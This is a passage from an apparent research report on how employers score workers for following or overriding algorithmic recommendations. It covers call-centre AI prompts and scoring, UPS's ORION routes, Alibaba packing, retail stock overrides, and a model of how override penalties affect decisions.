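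The first system follows the call as it happens and suggests what the agent should say or do next. Bannon (2023), in *AI in the Workplace Is Already Here. The First Battleground?*, describes a demonstration in which the software company Nice re-enacted a hotel guest's complaint about a bad smell. As the guest grew angrier, advice such as "Take ownership and be empathetic" appeared on the agent's screen.

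The second system usually works from a transcript. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) describes how a language model reads the transcript and answers yes-or-no questions about it, such as "Did the agent acknowledge the customer's concern?" Human reviewers typically check fewer than 5% of calls, while software can score all of them.

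Co-op Legal Services, a British firm that advises people on wills and probate, recently introduced automated call scoring for dozens of staff. Bot Mutiny's *Co-op AI Call Monitoring Scores Probate Staff* (2026) summarises a Guardian report that an OpenAI model assesses more than 50 aspects of each call and gives managers pass and fail results. The firm uses the results partly to find ways for staff to sell more. It says the AI is a support tool and doesn't make decisions.

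An employer can turn the two systems into a compliance score in five steps.

1. The employer decides what a good call should include, such as an offer of extra insurance cover.
2. During the call, the first system suggests making the offer.
3. The agent makes the offer or does something else.
4. After the call, the second system looks for the offer in the transcript.
5. A manager sees the score and may use it to decide on bonuses, promotion or discipline.

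An agent who follows the prompt will pass that item, but one who leaves out the offer because the caller's kitchen is flooding will fail it, just like one who forgot. On a ten-item form, leaving out the offer and a cheerful greeting would cut the score to 80%, even if the caller was grateful. The form could allow "not applicable", but the model would still have to work out from the transcript why the agent skipped the item. It might not be able to if the reason was in the customer's file and nobody mentioned it on the call.

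Employers may have good reasons to insist on some phrases, such as a legally required warning, but insisting on sales offers or expressions of sympathy in the same way causes problems.

A case similar to the flooded kitchen occurred at HomeServe, a US company that sells home-repair plans. Its AI assistant, Charlie, wrongly indicated to the agent Johnathan Bragg that a caller wanted to enrol in a plan. The man's water pipe had burst, and he was furious about waiting for a repair. When Bragg repeated the suggested line, "I see you're trying to enroll", the man lost his temper. Bannon reports that the company already required agents to say certain words and penalised them if they didn't. It was also planning to start scoring agents and to have Charlie suggest the "next best action", such as selling water-line cover to someone who already had gas-line cover. HomeServe said that following the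 new suggestions would be voluntary. But if the scores counted whether agents offered the cover, they would have a reason to treat the suggestion as an instruction.

Some AI systems need constant correction even on calm calls. For *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant*, Qin, Liu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 agents at a Chinese power company's call centre, where an AI assistant transcribes calls and fills in forms. The agents liked scrolling back to find an address they had missed, and one used the transcript to finish a call when his headset failed. But the assistant split up phone numbers and transcribed accented speech poorly. It also chose a power supply unit based on the customer's address, and a wrong choice could misdirect the job. One team leader said accepting the defaults without checking them would cause "many errors".

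### Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study

The largest study of agents following live suggestions, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), found that the suggestions helped on average. It covered 5,172 agents who gave technical support by text chat to small US businesses. The agents worked for a large software company and its subcontractors, mostly in the Philippines. From autumn 2020, the company gave 1,636 of them a tool built on GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. The tool suggested replies and linked to technical documents, and agents could use, edit or ignore what it offered.

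The company couldn't train everyone at once, so people on the same team got the tool at different times. The researchers compared how each agent's work changed after they got the tool with how other agents' work changed over the same months. Simply comparing agents with and without the tool would have been misleading, because those who got it were resolving 2.0 chats an hour before they had it, against 1.7 for those who never did.

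The tool raised the number of chats agents resolved per hour by 15%, or about 0.3. On average, customer satisfaction and the share of chats resolved hardly changed.

Weaker agents gained most from the tool. The researchers ranked agents by their speed, resolution rate and customer satisfaction before they got it. With the tool, the lowest fifth resolved 36% more problems an hour. The top fifth's output did not change significantly, and their resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the suggestions may have distracted the best agents, or led them to accept an adequate reply when they could have written a better one.

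### Why closer followers gained more

The researchers measured "adherence" as the share of suggestions that an agent either copied or closely matched in their own typing. This is a compliance rate, and it includes cases where the agent would have written much the same thing anyway. Adherence averaged 38%, so agents did not follow most of the tool's suggestions.

Agents who followed more suggestions in their first month gained more from the tool. Output rose by about 10% among the fifth of agents who followed the fewest suggestions and by close to 25% among the fifth who followed the most. A manager could easily take this as a reason to set an adherence target.

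Following the tool's suggestions may well have made agents more productive. It let them see how customers reacted to phrases they wouldn't otherwise have tried. During outages, agents who had followed the tool closely still finished chats faster than before they got it, while those who had often ignored it didn't. But outages were rare, so these estimates are rough. People who are keen to learn may also be more willing to try suggestions, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that close followers might have improved for other reasons or might have been the people the tool suited best.

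The third of agents who followed the tool least began by accepting under 20% of its suggestions, and by the fifth month they had raised that rate by more than half. This suggests that sceptics came to value the advice. However, the most skilled agents increased their adherence just as quickly, although they gained little and the quality of their chats slipped. Agents earned bonuses for targets such as chats per hour and resolution rate, and managers thought these bonuses made up 20% to 40% of take-home pay. An agent trying to get through more chats might accept a passable reply because it saves typing.

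Even if following suggestions caused all of the difference between the groups, many of the suggestions could still have been wrong. Suppose the tool makes 80 good suggestions and 20 bad ones. Following a good one saves a minute and following a bad one wastes two, so a worker who follows all 100 still saves 40 minutes overall.

| What the agent does | Compliance rate | Minutes saved |
|---|---|---|
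| Follows half the good and half the bad suggestions | 50% | 20 |
| Follows every suggestion | 100% | 40 |
| Follows only the good suggestions | 80% | 80 |

The third agent saves twice as much time as the second by rejecting the bad suggestions, and a target of 100% would remove that advantage. Someone who compared only the first two agents would miss this, because of those two, the one who follows more suggestions saves more time.

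The study can't show which of these agents the real ones resembled, because the researchers didn't judge whether individual suggestions were right. They also didn't test an adherence target. The agents were free to ignore the tool, and their bonuses depended on results. The tool is several generations old, and a current model would probably make fewer mistakes, which would strengthen the case for following it.

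### What the tool learned from experts

The tool helped weaker agents largely because it had learned from stronger ones. Its developers trained it on past chats labelled with outcomes such as whether the agent had solved the problem and how long it took. They gave extra weight to chats by top performers, who tend to ask more questions before offering a solution. After the tool arrived, low-skilled agents wrote more like high-skilled ones.

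Those experts' later chats also go into training the tool. If an expert rejects a suggestion and finds a better answer, the chat gives the developers an example that the tool didn't have. If the expert accepts the suggestion, the chat mostly repeats what the tool already produces. Experts who stop departing from it may therefore save a little time today while leaving it less able to handle new problems, such as a fault in a product that has just changed. (Retraining on accepted advice can also preserve errors, which a later section explains.)

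This remains a worry about the future. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign that the tool was getting worse, since agents who started with a later version gained about as much in their first month as those who had started earlier. The tool also gave no suggestions when it had too little data on a topic, so experts still had to write their own answers to some unusual questions. One manager told the researchers that some contact centres already ask skilled agents to review suggestions and write better ones.

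### Coaching and discretion

AI can also assess calls without telling agents what to say during them. *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity* (Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues, 2025) examines a European financial company where each agent had regular one-to-one sessions with a trainer. The trainers had been choosing three calls per agent to review, and both they and the agents complained that these were often unrepresentative. In 2023, the company gave the trainers of two of its five teams an AI analysis of every call, including its topic, the time the customer spent on hold and the agent's use of filler words. The trainers decided what to pass on, and agents never had direct access to the results.

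The researchers analysed nearly 188,000 calls by 147 agents and found that the new training cut average handling time by about a minute, or roughly 10%. Newer agents improved more than experienced ones (17% against 7%), mainly because they put customers on hold less. Customer satisfaction may have risen slightly. Only two teams switched to the new training, each with its own trainer, so some of the improvement could be due to those trainers. The study also compared two kinds of coaching, so it can't show that coaching works better than scoring people on the same data.

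AI call assessments may be more useful for coaching than for evaluating performance. Partnership on AI's *Major Themes and Findings* describes employers that used the assessments only for coaching and others that fed them directly into performance evaluations. Workers who got coaching could put the feedback in context and adopt the suggestions that made sense. Evaluations often lacked that context.

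A study of how staff pass on customers' requests gives employers a more specific reason to leave room for judgement. Roddel's *Humans vs. automation* summarises the research, which covered 79,994 calls to a North American technology company with more than 180 agents. Agents sometimes passed a problem to someone other than the colleague the company's routing system had selected, out of habit or because they knew the person. This generally made the service worse, but it helped when the agent was an expert or the problem was especially difficult.

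So some staff can beat automated routing, but only on certain calls. If the same is true of live prompts, a single compliance target for everybody would restrict experts on the calls where their judgement was most useful. Dropping the system and letting everyone follow their habits would probably produce worse results than keeping it.

### How agents lose marks and challenge them

Lise Hildebrand Stern, who worked at a call centre for the US cable company Spectrum, told Bannon that an AI system marked her down for not using certain keywords. She never found out what they were. Her supervisor listened to her calls and said she seemed to be doing a really good job, but her scores kept falling and she quit after nine months. Spectrum's parent company said the automated analysis was only one part of its reviews and that employees also got human input.

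At Comcast, another cable company, Chasity Miller scored very well. She thought the system was fairer than a manager who heard only one or two of her calls a week, but didn't think she was better than her colleagues. She found it easy to use the words it rewarded, such as "superfast", while many experienced agents "aren't saying the magic words". A former colleague with a Filipino accent said her scores fell below the required level after AI scoring began, although she had ranked among the top 100 agents for four years. Comcast said it scored words and phrases and had switched off measurement of pitch and tone.

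Mayilvaghanan and colleagues, who work for the call-centre software company Observe.AI, tested how easily irrelevant details could change a score. They took 3,000 real transcripts and altered details such as the agent's name or whether the agent said "I understand" or "I am so incredibly sorry to hear that". They had 18 language models assess both versions. Between 5.4% and 13.0% of the models' yes-or-no answers changed. On a form with 50 questions, that would be about three to seven answers, although changes in opposite directions could cancel out in the total.

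Details of an agent's past performance had the largest effect, changing up to 16.4% of the models' answers. If an employer lets the model see old scores, marks lost for one sensible departure from a prompt may affect how it judges the agent's later calls. Telling the models to be fair helped only modestly.

Scoring can also place conflicting demands on agents. *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace* (Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe, 2026) reports on interviews with 34 call-centre workers in Britain and Greece in 2022 and early 2023. One worker at the British telecoms company BT knew nearly all the procedures but still had to follow mandatory scripts, which made calls longer while managers wanted them shorter. A worker at the outsourcing company Teleperformance in Greece said the job was in some way not about helping callers: "you are meant to please the system." Bonuses there depended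 on a mix of statistics and two evaluations a week. The researchers found many interviewees through unions and personal contacts, so the interviews can't show how common these complaints are.

Pannini and Benassi (2026), in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, surveyed workers in British telecoms and finance call centres and found that 81.3% faced constant voice recording, typically with software that judged the emotion in the call. Workers described unexplained drops in their scores, and union representatives said the scores could change the variable part of someone's pay by up to 40%. The Markup's *Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare* (2026) reports that nurses in Kaiser's call centres think monitoring and AI put speed and savings ahead of quality and safety.

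To challenge a score, an agent needs to know what the system checked for and find someone who can change it. Hildebrand Stern had a sympathetic supervisor but no list of keywords. Comcast agents told Bannon that they generally couldn't challenge their scores, even though raises and promotions depended on them. The company said agents could challenge scores at any time through their supervisors or at group meetings. Pannini and Benassi found that workers felt less negative about the tools where managers could correct the AI's mistakes and workers could dispute a score.

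Unions sometimes defend workers against discipline, but complete records of calls have made this harder. Sean O'Brady, who studies call-centre work at McMaster University in Canada, explains why in an interview in *Angry callers, complex calls* (Isaacs, 2026). Unions could once answer a complaint about one bad call by pointing to a year of good results. Now a manager who wants to dismiss someone can search AI-generated transcripts for every mistake that person has made. Such a search would find mistakes by even top performers, but arbitrators often don't see the evidence as targeted. Some unions have negotiated limits on using performance data for discipline, and one agreement forbids keyword searches of calls.

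### Penalties for rejecting a wrong prompt

There is very little direct evidence that call centres penalise agents for rejecting bad advice. None of these studies, surveys or news reports describes an agent losing marks or pay for rejecting a prompt that turned out to be wrong.

HomeServe comes closest, because it penalised agents for leaving out required words and gave Bragg a prompt that was plainly wrong. But he followed the prompt, and Bannon doesn't report that Bragg would have lost anything by ignoring it. Hildebrand Stern lost marks on calls that her supervisor liked, but she didn't know which words she had missed, so nobody can tell whether using them would have made the calls better or worse.

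In *Written Comments for AI Insight Forum on Workforce*, Salaam told US senators on behalf of the Communications Workers of America that agents can also be disciplined for following prompts, which often recommend wrong solutions that may break company policy. This is a union's account of what its members report, and it names no particular case. The union's survey of nearly 3,000 call-centre workers found that most thought automated feedback increased their stress, but that tools for looking up information or helping with training improved job satisfaction.

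The lack of documented cases doesn't show that such penalties are rare. To identify one, someone would need to see the prompt, what the agent said instead, how the call was scored and whether the customer's problem was solved. The employer or its software supplier may hold all of these records, but an agent who loses points probably won't have kept a copy of the prompt. Qin and colleagues relied on what agents told them about ignoring the software's emotion alerts, and suggest that future researchers compare the number of alerts with how often agents override them. Researchers would also need to check whether the alerts were right.

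## Logistics: planned routes, packing instructions and stock orders

Delivery companies often have records of both what was recommended and what workers did, which are hard to get from call centres. Their software stores the planned order of a day's stops, and the driver's handheld computer logs when and where each delivery took place. A warehouse can compare the box an algorithm chose with the one a worker used, and a retailer can compare a recommended order with what a store bought. These records make it easy to count how often workers depart from recommendations, but they don't show why.

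The recommendation usually comes from an optimiser, a program that searches possible plans for the one with the lowest cost or highest expected profit. It can use only the information in its data, and workers often know things that the data leaves out.

| | Delivery route | Packing plan | Stock order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Order of the day's stops | Which box to use and how to fill it | What to stock, how much and when |
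| Typical data | Addresses, maps, promised times | Sizes of items and boxes | Past sales, stock records |
| What a worker may know | There is nowhere to park, or the gate is locked | A coat will squash flat, or an item is damaged | The fruit is soft, or there is a festival on Saturday |
| Departure in the log | A stop out of order | A different box | A changed quantity or date |

### How UPS's ORION plans a route

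The best-documented example is ORION, the system that tells UPS's 55,000 US delivery drivers the order in which to make their stops. Holland, Levis and colleagues (2017), in *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes*, describe how they and others at the company built it. A typical driver has 140 to 160 stops a day. Planners decide which packages go in which van, and ORION then looks for the order of stops with the lowest total cost:

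route cost = travel + waiting + lateness + moving customers from their usual place in the route

Travel includes the driver's time and mileage. Waiting and lateness apply when a driver arrives before or after the agreed time. The last cost is a penalty that keeps routes fairly similar from day to day. For example, if a customer is normally visited between third and tenth, ORION can put them fifteenth only if the savings elsewhere outweigh the penalty.

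UPS staff tested the first version, which had no such penalty, by driving its routes in cars for several months, and concluded that drivers couldn't use them. The order of stops changed so much from day to day that drivers would have had to hunt for packages in the van. The software also left deliveries to businesses until the end of the day, when drivers were due to collect packages from them, and the map showed some customers in the wrong place. A driver could have scored 100% for following these routes and still done the job badly.

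The team's second attempt started from the "base route", the standard sequence UPS planners had drawn up for each area, and discouraged left turns and zigzagging across busy streets. During a demonstration in 2007, the vice president of industrial engineering asked whether UPS had spent years "telling our drivers to do the wrong thing and rewarding them for it". Any score for following a plan can reward workers for doing the wrong thing, whether an engineer or an algorithm made the plan.

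UPS says ORION had saved $320 million by the end of 2015, against a cost of $295 million, and expected it to save $300 million to $400 million a year once every driver was using it. A finance group outside the project checked the figures. Holland and colleagues say that, on average, ORION's changes to the base route were better than drivers' changes. But they admit that it missed things a person would easily notice, and that some drivers could do better.

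### How UPS measured its drivers

UPS measured whether drivers followed ORION. Jack Levis, who championed the system at UPS, explains the policy in *Buzzwords, Hidden Dimensions, and Innovation*, an interview by Chiappinelli for the mapping-software company Esri. Levis says UPS measured drivers on things they could control, such as whether they maintained their map, overrode the system or followed its solution, rather than on the money they saved. He reasoned that if drivers did well on these measures, savings would result.

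BSR's *Looking Under the Hood* (2016), a case study based on interviews with UPS staff, explains why the company wanted such a measure. After the team that introduced ORION left a site, performance often dropped significantly, because local managers were still comparing drivers with their own past results. UPS also couldn't measure savings reliably over a few weeks. It therefore tracked early signs of success, including the percentage of time a driver followed the ORION route.

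The only figure for a target comes from *Meet ORION* (2014), by Teamsters for a Democratic Union (TDU), a reform group within the union that represents UPS drivers. It gives UPS's target as 85% "trace", meaning that drivers should follow the planned order 85% of the time. According to TDU, managers called in and harassed drivers who fell below that or drove more miles than ORION had projected. TDU was campaigning against UPS management and the union's leaders, and only about 7,000 drivers had used ORION by the end of 2013, so the target may not have applied everywhere or lasted. But Levis and BSR confirm that UPS measured adherence, so the dispute is about how managers used those measurements.

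How strict an 85% target is depends on how the company measures compliance. Suppose a driver with 150 stops finds a bridge closed and leaves the 25 stops beyond it until the afternoon. If the software counts those 25 stops as out of order, the driver scores 83% and misses the target because of one sensible decision. If it instead checks whether each stop after the first directly follows the same stop as in the plan, only three of 149 fail and the driver scores 98%. TDU doesn't explain which method UPS used.

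Some departures from the planned route are the driver's mistake. ORION may send a driver past three deliveries in the morning because stopping would cause longer delays later in the day. "Drivers hate that," Levis says, and he thinks people can't work through so many consequences in their heads. A driver who stops anyway may lose time overall without noticing.

Other departures happen because the plan is wrong. Drivers told TDU that ORION had sent them the wrong way down one-way streets and back and forth between the two sides of divided roads they couldn't cross. Sometimes the driver has to deliver a bulky item early to make room to move around inside the truck. TDU advised members given an instruction that made no sense to "put the problem back on management and then work as directed", which protects the driver but means the truck still takes the bad route.

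UPS announced in January 2020 that ORION would recalculate routes during the day as traffic, collections and deliveries changed, so TDU was wrong to think that the system could never take account of traffic. Better data can leave fewer things that only the driver knows, so a departure from the planned route that made sense in 2014 might now be a mistake. These accounts date mainly from ORION's introduction, and they don't establish how UPS assesses drivers today.

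### What other delivery companies measure

Companies still measure adherence in 2026, although some firms that sell the software warn against relying on it. *Driver Performance Management in 2026*, from the routing-software company Locus, lists "plan adherence" among the figures that managers should review each week. It also calls plan adherence the most misused measure on the list, because "high adherence to a bad plan produces bad outcomes efficiently". Locus says the result depends on both the driver and the quality of the plan.

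Locus' *Real-Time Driver Tracking vs. Driver Performance Management in 2026* also advertises the measure, reporting that an unnamed parcel company with more than 4,500 drivers raised "plan execution" from 75% to 92%. The percentage would rise whether drivers became more obedient or the plans became easier to follow.

Amazon gives more freedom to its Amazon Flex drivers, who deliver packages in blocks of time that they choose. Amazon Flex's *Optimizing your delivery route* (2025) says that Amazon plans their routes using the number of packages, the locations of stops, and past weather and traffic. Past traffic won't show that a road closed this morning. Amazon Flex's *How to adjust your delivery route for increased flexibility* (2026) tells UK drivers that they can regroup the suggested stops in the app if they still deliver every package, and mentions no penalty for doing so. This guidance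 doesn't show how Amazon treats the much larger group of drivers who work for its van contractors.

Another approach is to score drivers on results, not on the order of their stops. Curri's *Walmart Route Performance Scorecard* bases 60% of a driver's score on completing all assigned orders, 15% on completing assigned routes, 15% on checking in on time and 10% on stops per hour. A driver who goes around a closed road loses no marks if the packages still arrive and the pace holds up. But drivers can lose marks for things they don't control, such as long distances between stops, and the score affects whether they keep the route.

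### Learning from the drivers

A company can also use departures from its software's recommendations to improve the software. In 2021, Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran a public competition based on this idea, the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge. Amazon released data on thousands of routes that its drivers had completed in five US metropolitan areas. Competitors had to write software that predicted the order in which a driver would make the stops, which was often not the shortest. The organisers hoped to capture experienced drivers' unwritten knowledge of parking, traffic and awkward streets.

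The winners, William Cook, Stephan Held and Keld Helsgaun, looked for patterns in the routes, such as the order in which drivers covered the zones of a delivery area, and added them as constraints to a conventional optimiser. In effect, the competition scored software on how closely it followed the drivers. That has the same weakness as scoring drivers on how closely they follow software, because drivers have bad habits too. Amazon reduced the problem by grading the quality of each route, so that competitors could learn more from the good ones.

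UPS used drivers' records in a similar way while also measuring their adherence. It corrected its maps using GPS data from handheld computers and vans, which showed where drivers parked and where they left packages. Planners and other staff could also press a key to send a puzzling route to the specialists behind ORION, who used these reports to find faulty data and improve the algorithm. Asking whether drivers had maintained their maps supports this work because it rewards them for getting errors fixed, whereas asking whether they overrode the system gives them a reason to put up with an error until it is fixed.

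### Alibaba's packing experiment

A warehouse experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba shows how much a company can gain by adapting its instructions to its workers. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studied an algorithm that specified which box packers should use, which items to put in it and in what order, to leave as little empty space as possible. Packers departed from its instructions for 5.8% of packages, and on average this slowed packing.

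The researchers distinguished two kinds of departure. In an "information deviation", the worker knows something the algorithm doesn't and finds a better solution. A packer might see that a soft coat will fit into a smaller box. In a "complexity deviation", the worker dislikes the prescribed arrangement, can't manage it or chooses not to follow it exactly. A computer may fit nine rigid objects into a box with a centimetre to spare, but a person may give up and fetch a larger box.

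The researchers changed Alibaba's packing instructions rather than telling packers to try harder. They trained a model to predict which packages packers were likely to move to a larger box. For those packages, the new algorithm adjusted the instructions in advance to make a switch less likely. The researchers then randomly assigned orders to the old or new algorithm.

Workers using the old instructions switched to a larger box for 29.5% of the packages that the model singled out. The new instructions cut this to 23.8% and reduced the average packing time for these packages by 4.5%. The time saving is surprisingly large, given that workers switched boxes for only about six fewer packages in every hundred. If those packages accounted for all of it, each avoided switch would have saved roughly four-fifths of the time needed to pack an average package. Perhaps the new instructions also made packing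 easier for workers who wouldn't have switched anyway.

Miller (2020), in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, reports that the change could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year. Managers who saw only the overall compliance rate would have had little reason to look for these savings, because packers were already following 94.2% of instructions. The problem was concentrated in a group of packages where packers switched boxes nearly a third of the time.

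The experiment shows that a company may benefit from changing its instructions even when they would work if everyone followed them perfectly. It doesn't show that every departure should change the algorithm. It dealt with switches to larger boxes, so it is weaker evidence about what to do when a worker has better information.

### When overriding a stock recommendation pays

Retailers have better evidence on whether overrides make money. Store managers may override the timing of a recommended order as well as its size. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), the abstract of a talk about another field experiment, reports that managers constantly put off recommended orders and rushed to place orders the system hadn't recommended. The researchers attribute these choices to managers' biases, but a late truck or a full stockroom could also explain them.

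Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* directly tested the value of overrides at a retailer of replacement car parts. The retailer's software flagged products to remove from particular stores. The company's merchants, who decide what the stores sell, could overrule the software and keep a part on the shelf. For each of 4,397 flagged parts, the retailer followed the software in a randomly chosen 15% of stores and the merchant's decision in the rest.

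Because stores were randomly assigned to follow the software or not, the difference in profit measures the effect of the merchants' overrides. Overall, the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. They raised profits on products with growing sales and lowered them on products with steady or declining sales. The gain on a growing product in a given store was more than twice the loss on a steady or declining one, but sales of most of the flagged parts were no longer growing.

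Merchants may have done well with growing products because past sales are a poor guide to future demand for them. For instance, few people need replacement parts for a new car model, but demand will rise as the cars age. The retailer would therefore lose money by either banning all overrides or allowing them without limit. On these results, it should let merchants make the decisions on growing products and follow the software on the rest.

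FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* summarises a study by Choi, Forker and colleagues that also examined a car-parts retailer. The company sells nearly half a million different parts, but an average store has room for only about 25,000. A model recommends which parts to stock at thousands of stores, and a handful of managers can override it. In the product category the researchers studied, managers overrode 48% of recommendations.

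The researchers judged that in 38% of all decisions, managers overrode the model when they probably shouldn't have, and in another 10% they missed a chance to improve on it. The shares of the other two outcomes can be estimated from those figures.

| Share of all decisions | Model probably right | Model probably wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Managers followed it | About 42% | 10% |
| Managers overrode it | 38% | About 10% |

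The managers overrode about half of the wrong recommendations and nearly half of the right ones. They made the right decision 53% of the time, but would have been right about 80% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation. This comparison depends on the researchers' judgement of which choices were right, and unlike Kesavan and Kushwaha, the researchers didn't randomly assign stores to follow the software.

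Yet Choi and colleagues found that managers improved on the model when it had little past data or demand was volatile, which fits the experiment's result for growing products. Managers seemed to recognise these cases, but only slightly. The odds of an override were 10% higher for a new product than for a five-year-old one, and 5.71% higher for parts with volatile demand than for those with steadier demand.

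Job titles don't reliably show who should have discretion either. AICPA & CIMA, which represent accountants, report from the same study that analysts who specialized in choosing stock made worse decisions than generalists. The value of their intervention depended greatly on whether they could gather varied information that the model didn't have.

Some overrides had more to do with pressure than with information. The retailer supplied both its own stores and independent ones, whose owners were more worried about spending cash and suspected that the model was a sales ploy. Managers overrode the model no more often for independent stores, but 37% of those overrides cut the recommended stock, compared with 7% for company stores, and managers often left out parts that would probably have sold. Override rates alone would not have shown this difference.

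### One departure, three possible causes

Suppose three drivers each postpone the same stop until the afternoon, against the plan. The first dislikes driving past a customer's door and doesn't realise that the planned order saves time later. This is a mistake, and the company should explain the route to the driver. The second has found a fault in the model's data: the map shows the entrance on the wrong side of a divided road. The company should correct the map. The third has found the street closed by a burst water main, which no planner could have known that morning, so the company should do nothing. A compliance score would mark all three drivers down by the same amount.

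Locus suggests separating these cases by whether the departures form a pattern. Departures that recur in the same territory or at the same kind of location are treated as information about the plan, and random ones as information about the driver. This would probably catch the faulty map. But the burst main happens only once, so it would look like the driver's fault, and if most drivers hate passing a customer's door, their shared mistake would look like a fault in the plan. A company can use the pattern to decide where to look first, but it still has to ask the drivers or visit the street.

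## How a penalty changes the decision to object

A driver who loses marks for every departure from the planned route has a reason to follow it even when it is probably wrong. The driver can still object, but needs to be surer of being right for the objection to be worth the lost marks. A short calculation shows how much surer the driver needs to be.

### How sure the worker has to be

Suppose a worker can either follow a recommendation or override it, and exactly one of those choices is right. Let *q* be the worker's own estimate of the probability that the recommendation is wrong. Let *b* be what the worker personally gains from a right decision, which might be a bonus, professional pride or one less complaint to deal with. Let *k* be the penalty for overriding, which applies whether or not the override was correct. On average, the worker can expect:

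from following: (1 − q) × b

from overriding: q × b − k

Overriding is worthwhile when the second amount is larger than the first, which works out as:

**q > 1/2 + k/(2b)**

With no penalty, the threshold is 0.5, so the worker does whatever is more likely to be right. If b is 10 and k is 6, the threshold rises to 0.8, and a worker who is 75% sure that the advice is wrong will follow it anyway. If k is 10, even a worker who is certain has no reason to override, because the penalty cancels the 10 gained from a correct override. With any larger penalty, the worker does better by following advice they know to be wrong.

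This calculation includes the customer's or patient's loss only as far as b reflects it. Suppose a nurse is 70% sure that an alert is wrong, and a wrong decision would do the patient 1,000 units of harm on the same scale. Overriding the alert would spare the patient 400 units on average (70% of 1,000 minus 30% of 1,000). But the nurse would gain only 4 and lose 6 to the penalty, so a nurse who considered only their own stake would follow the alert. If the nurse cared enough about the patient to raise b to 30, the threshold would fall to 0.6 and the nurse would object. A penalty therefore has less effect on workers who care more about the result.

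Under some targets, such as NaviHealth's 1% margin on length of stay, the penalty for an override depends on how close the worker already is to the limit. Suppose an employer requires staff to accept 90 of every 100 recommendations. The first ten overrides carry no penalty, but the eleventh may lose the worker a bonus. A sensible worker will save the ten for the cases where they are surest or where most is at stake, which may be what the employer wants. But if 15 of the 100 recommendations are mistakes that the worker can spot, the worker has to let at least five of them through to meet the target.

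A penalty can also make overrides look better while decisions get worse. Suppose a worker thinks 100 recommendations are probably wrong, with 20 at each of five confidence levels: 55%, 65%, 75%, 85% and 95%. Assume these estimates are accurate.

| | No penalty (threshold 0.5) | Penalty of 6 (threshold 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct overrides | 75 | 36 |
| Mistaken overrides | 25 | 4 |
| Right advice followed | 0 | 21 |
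| Uncorrected errors | 0 | 39 |
| **Overrides that were correct** | 75% | 90% |
| **Right decisions** | 75 | 57 |

A manager who checked only the overrides would conclude that the penalty had taught the worker to object more carefully.

The result would be different if the worker were overconfident. At the car-parts retailer that Choi and colleagues studied, probably only about one override in five was right. If those managers felt 80% sure when they were right only half the time, a threshold of 0.8 would be about right for them. But the same penalty would also discourage a colleague with well-founded doubts from objecting.

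### When only mistaken overrides cost extra

The UC Davis nurse who doubted a sepsis alert feared discipline only if overriding it proved to be a mistake. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) analyse this kind of penalty in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. Their main example is a judge who gets an algorithm's advice on whether to release a defendant or keep them in jail.

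The algorithm's advice can affect the judge in two ways. It gives the judge information, since a defendant whom the algorithm rates as high-risk is probably riskier than they seem in court. It also changes what the judge stands to lose. Releasing someone who then commits a crime is worse for the judge if the algorithm had recommended jail. McLaughlin and Spiess call this second effect *recommendation-dependent preferences*.

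In their model, a judge with no such worry releases a defendant if the risk of a crime or missed court date is no higher than

cost of a wrongful jailing ÷ (cost of a wrongful jailing + cost of a wrongful release)

Suppose a judge assigns a loss of 10 to a wrongful jailing and 30 to a wrongful release. The judge will release a defendant whose risk is below 10/(10+30), or 25%. If the algorithm recommends jail and the judge expects an extra loss of 20 when they ignore it and the release goes badly, the threshold falls to 10/(10+30+20), or about 17%. The judge then jails defendants whose risk is between 17% and 25% for fear of blame, even though that risk estimate already accounts for everything the recommendation revealed about them.

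This extra loss does less damage than a flat penalty of the same size, because a judge who is confident of being right doesn't expect to incur it. McLaughlin and Spiess give an example that makes the difference easy to calculate. The judge and the algorithm each get a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The defendant will reoffend if the two numbers add up to 1 or more. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the judge or the algorithm alone would be wrong 25% of the time. If the algorithm recommends jail whenever its number is above one half, a judge who combines that advice with their own number is wrong only 12.5% of the time.

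The table shows what happens to those errors when the judge's own stake is 10 and overriding carries a penalty.

| Size of penalty | Every override: confidence needed | Every override: wrong decisions | Mistaken overrides only: confidence needed | Mistaken overrides only: wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 12.5% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 6 | 80% | 17.0% | 62% | 13.2% |
| 10 | 100% | 25.0% | 67% | 13.9% |
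| 30 | Never overrides | 25.0% | 80% | 17.0% |

With a flat penalty of 10, the judge always follows the algorithm's recommendation, so having a judge brings no benefit. A penalty on only mistaken overrides has to be 30 to do as much harm as a flat penalty of 6, and no penalty of that kind would stop a judge who was certain the algorithm was wrong from overriding it.

Either way, people give the recommendation more weight than it deserves, but they can still be better off with it. In this example, even a judge who needs to be 80% sure before objecting makes fewer mistakes than one who gets no advice.

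McLaughlin and Spiess offer two explanations for the extra loss. One is institutional, in that a judge who departs from the advice may face an audit or a public backlash. The other is psychological. People tend to feel losses more strongly than gains, and may treat the recommended action as the starting point from which they measure both. If the psychological explanation is right, some workers will hesitate to override a recommendation even when their employer doesn't punish anyone for it. The model can't show how large either effect is in a real court or hospital. One remedy it suggests is for the algorithm to give no recommendation when it is least certain, so that people use their own information freely.

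### Managers who paid less for better decisions

Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam ran a laboratory experiment to test whether managers forgive people for overriding AI advice when the override turns out well. The managers decided how much to reward people who had received the advice.

In a simple diagnostic task, the decision-makers saw an algorithm's recommendation, had some relevant knowledge of their own, and chose whether to follow the advice. Managers then set the decision-makers' bonuses. The managers could see all the recommendations in some versions of the experiment and only one or none in others, and they couldn't punish anyone for departing from a recommendation they couldn't see.

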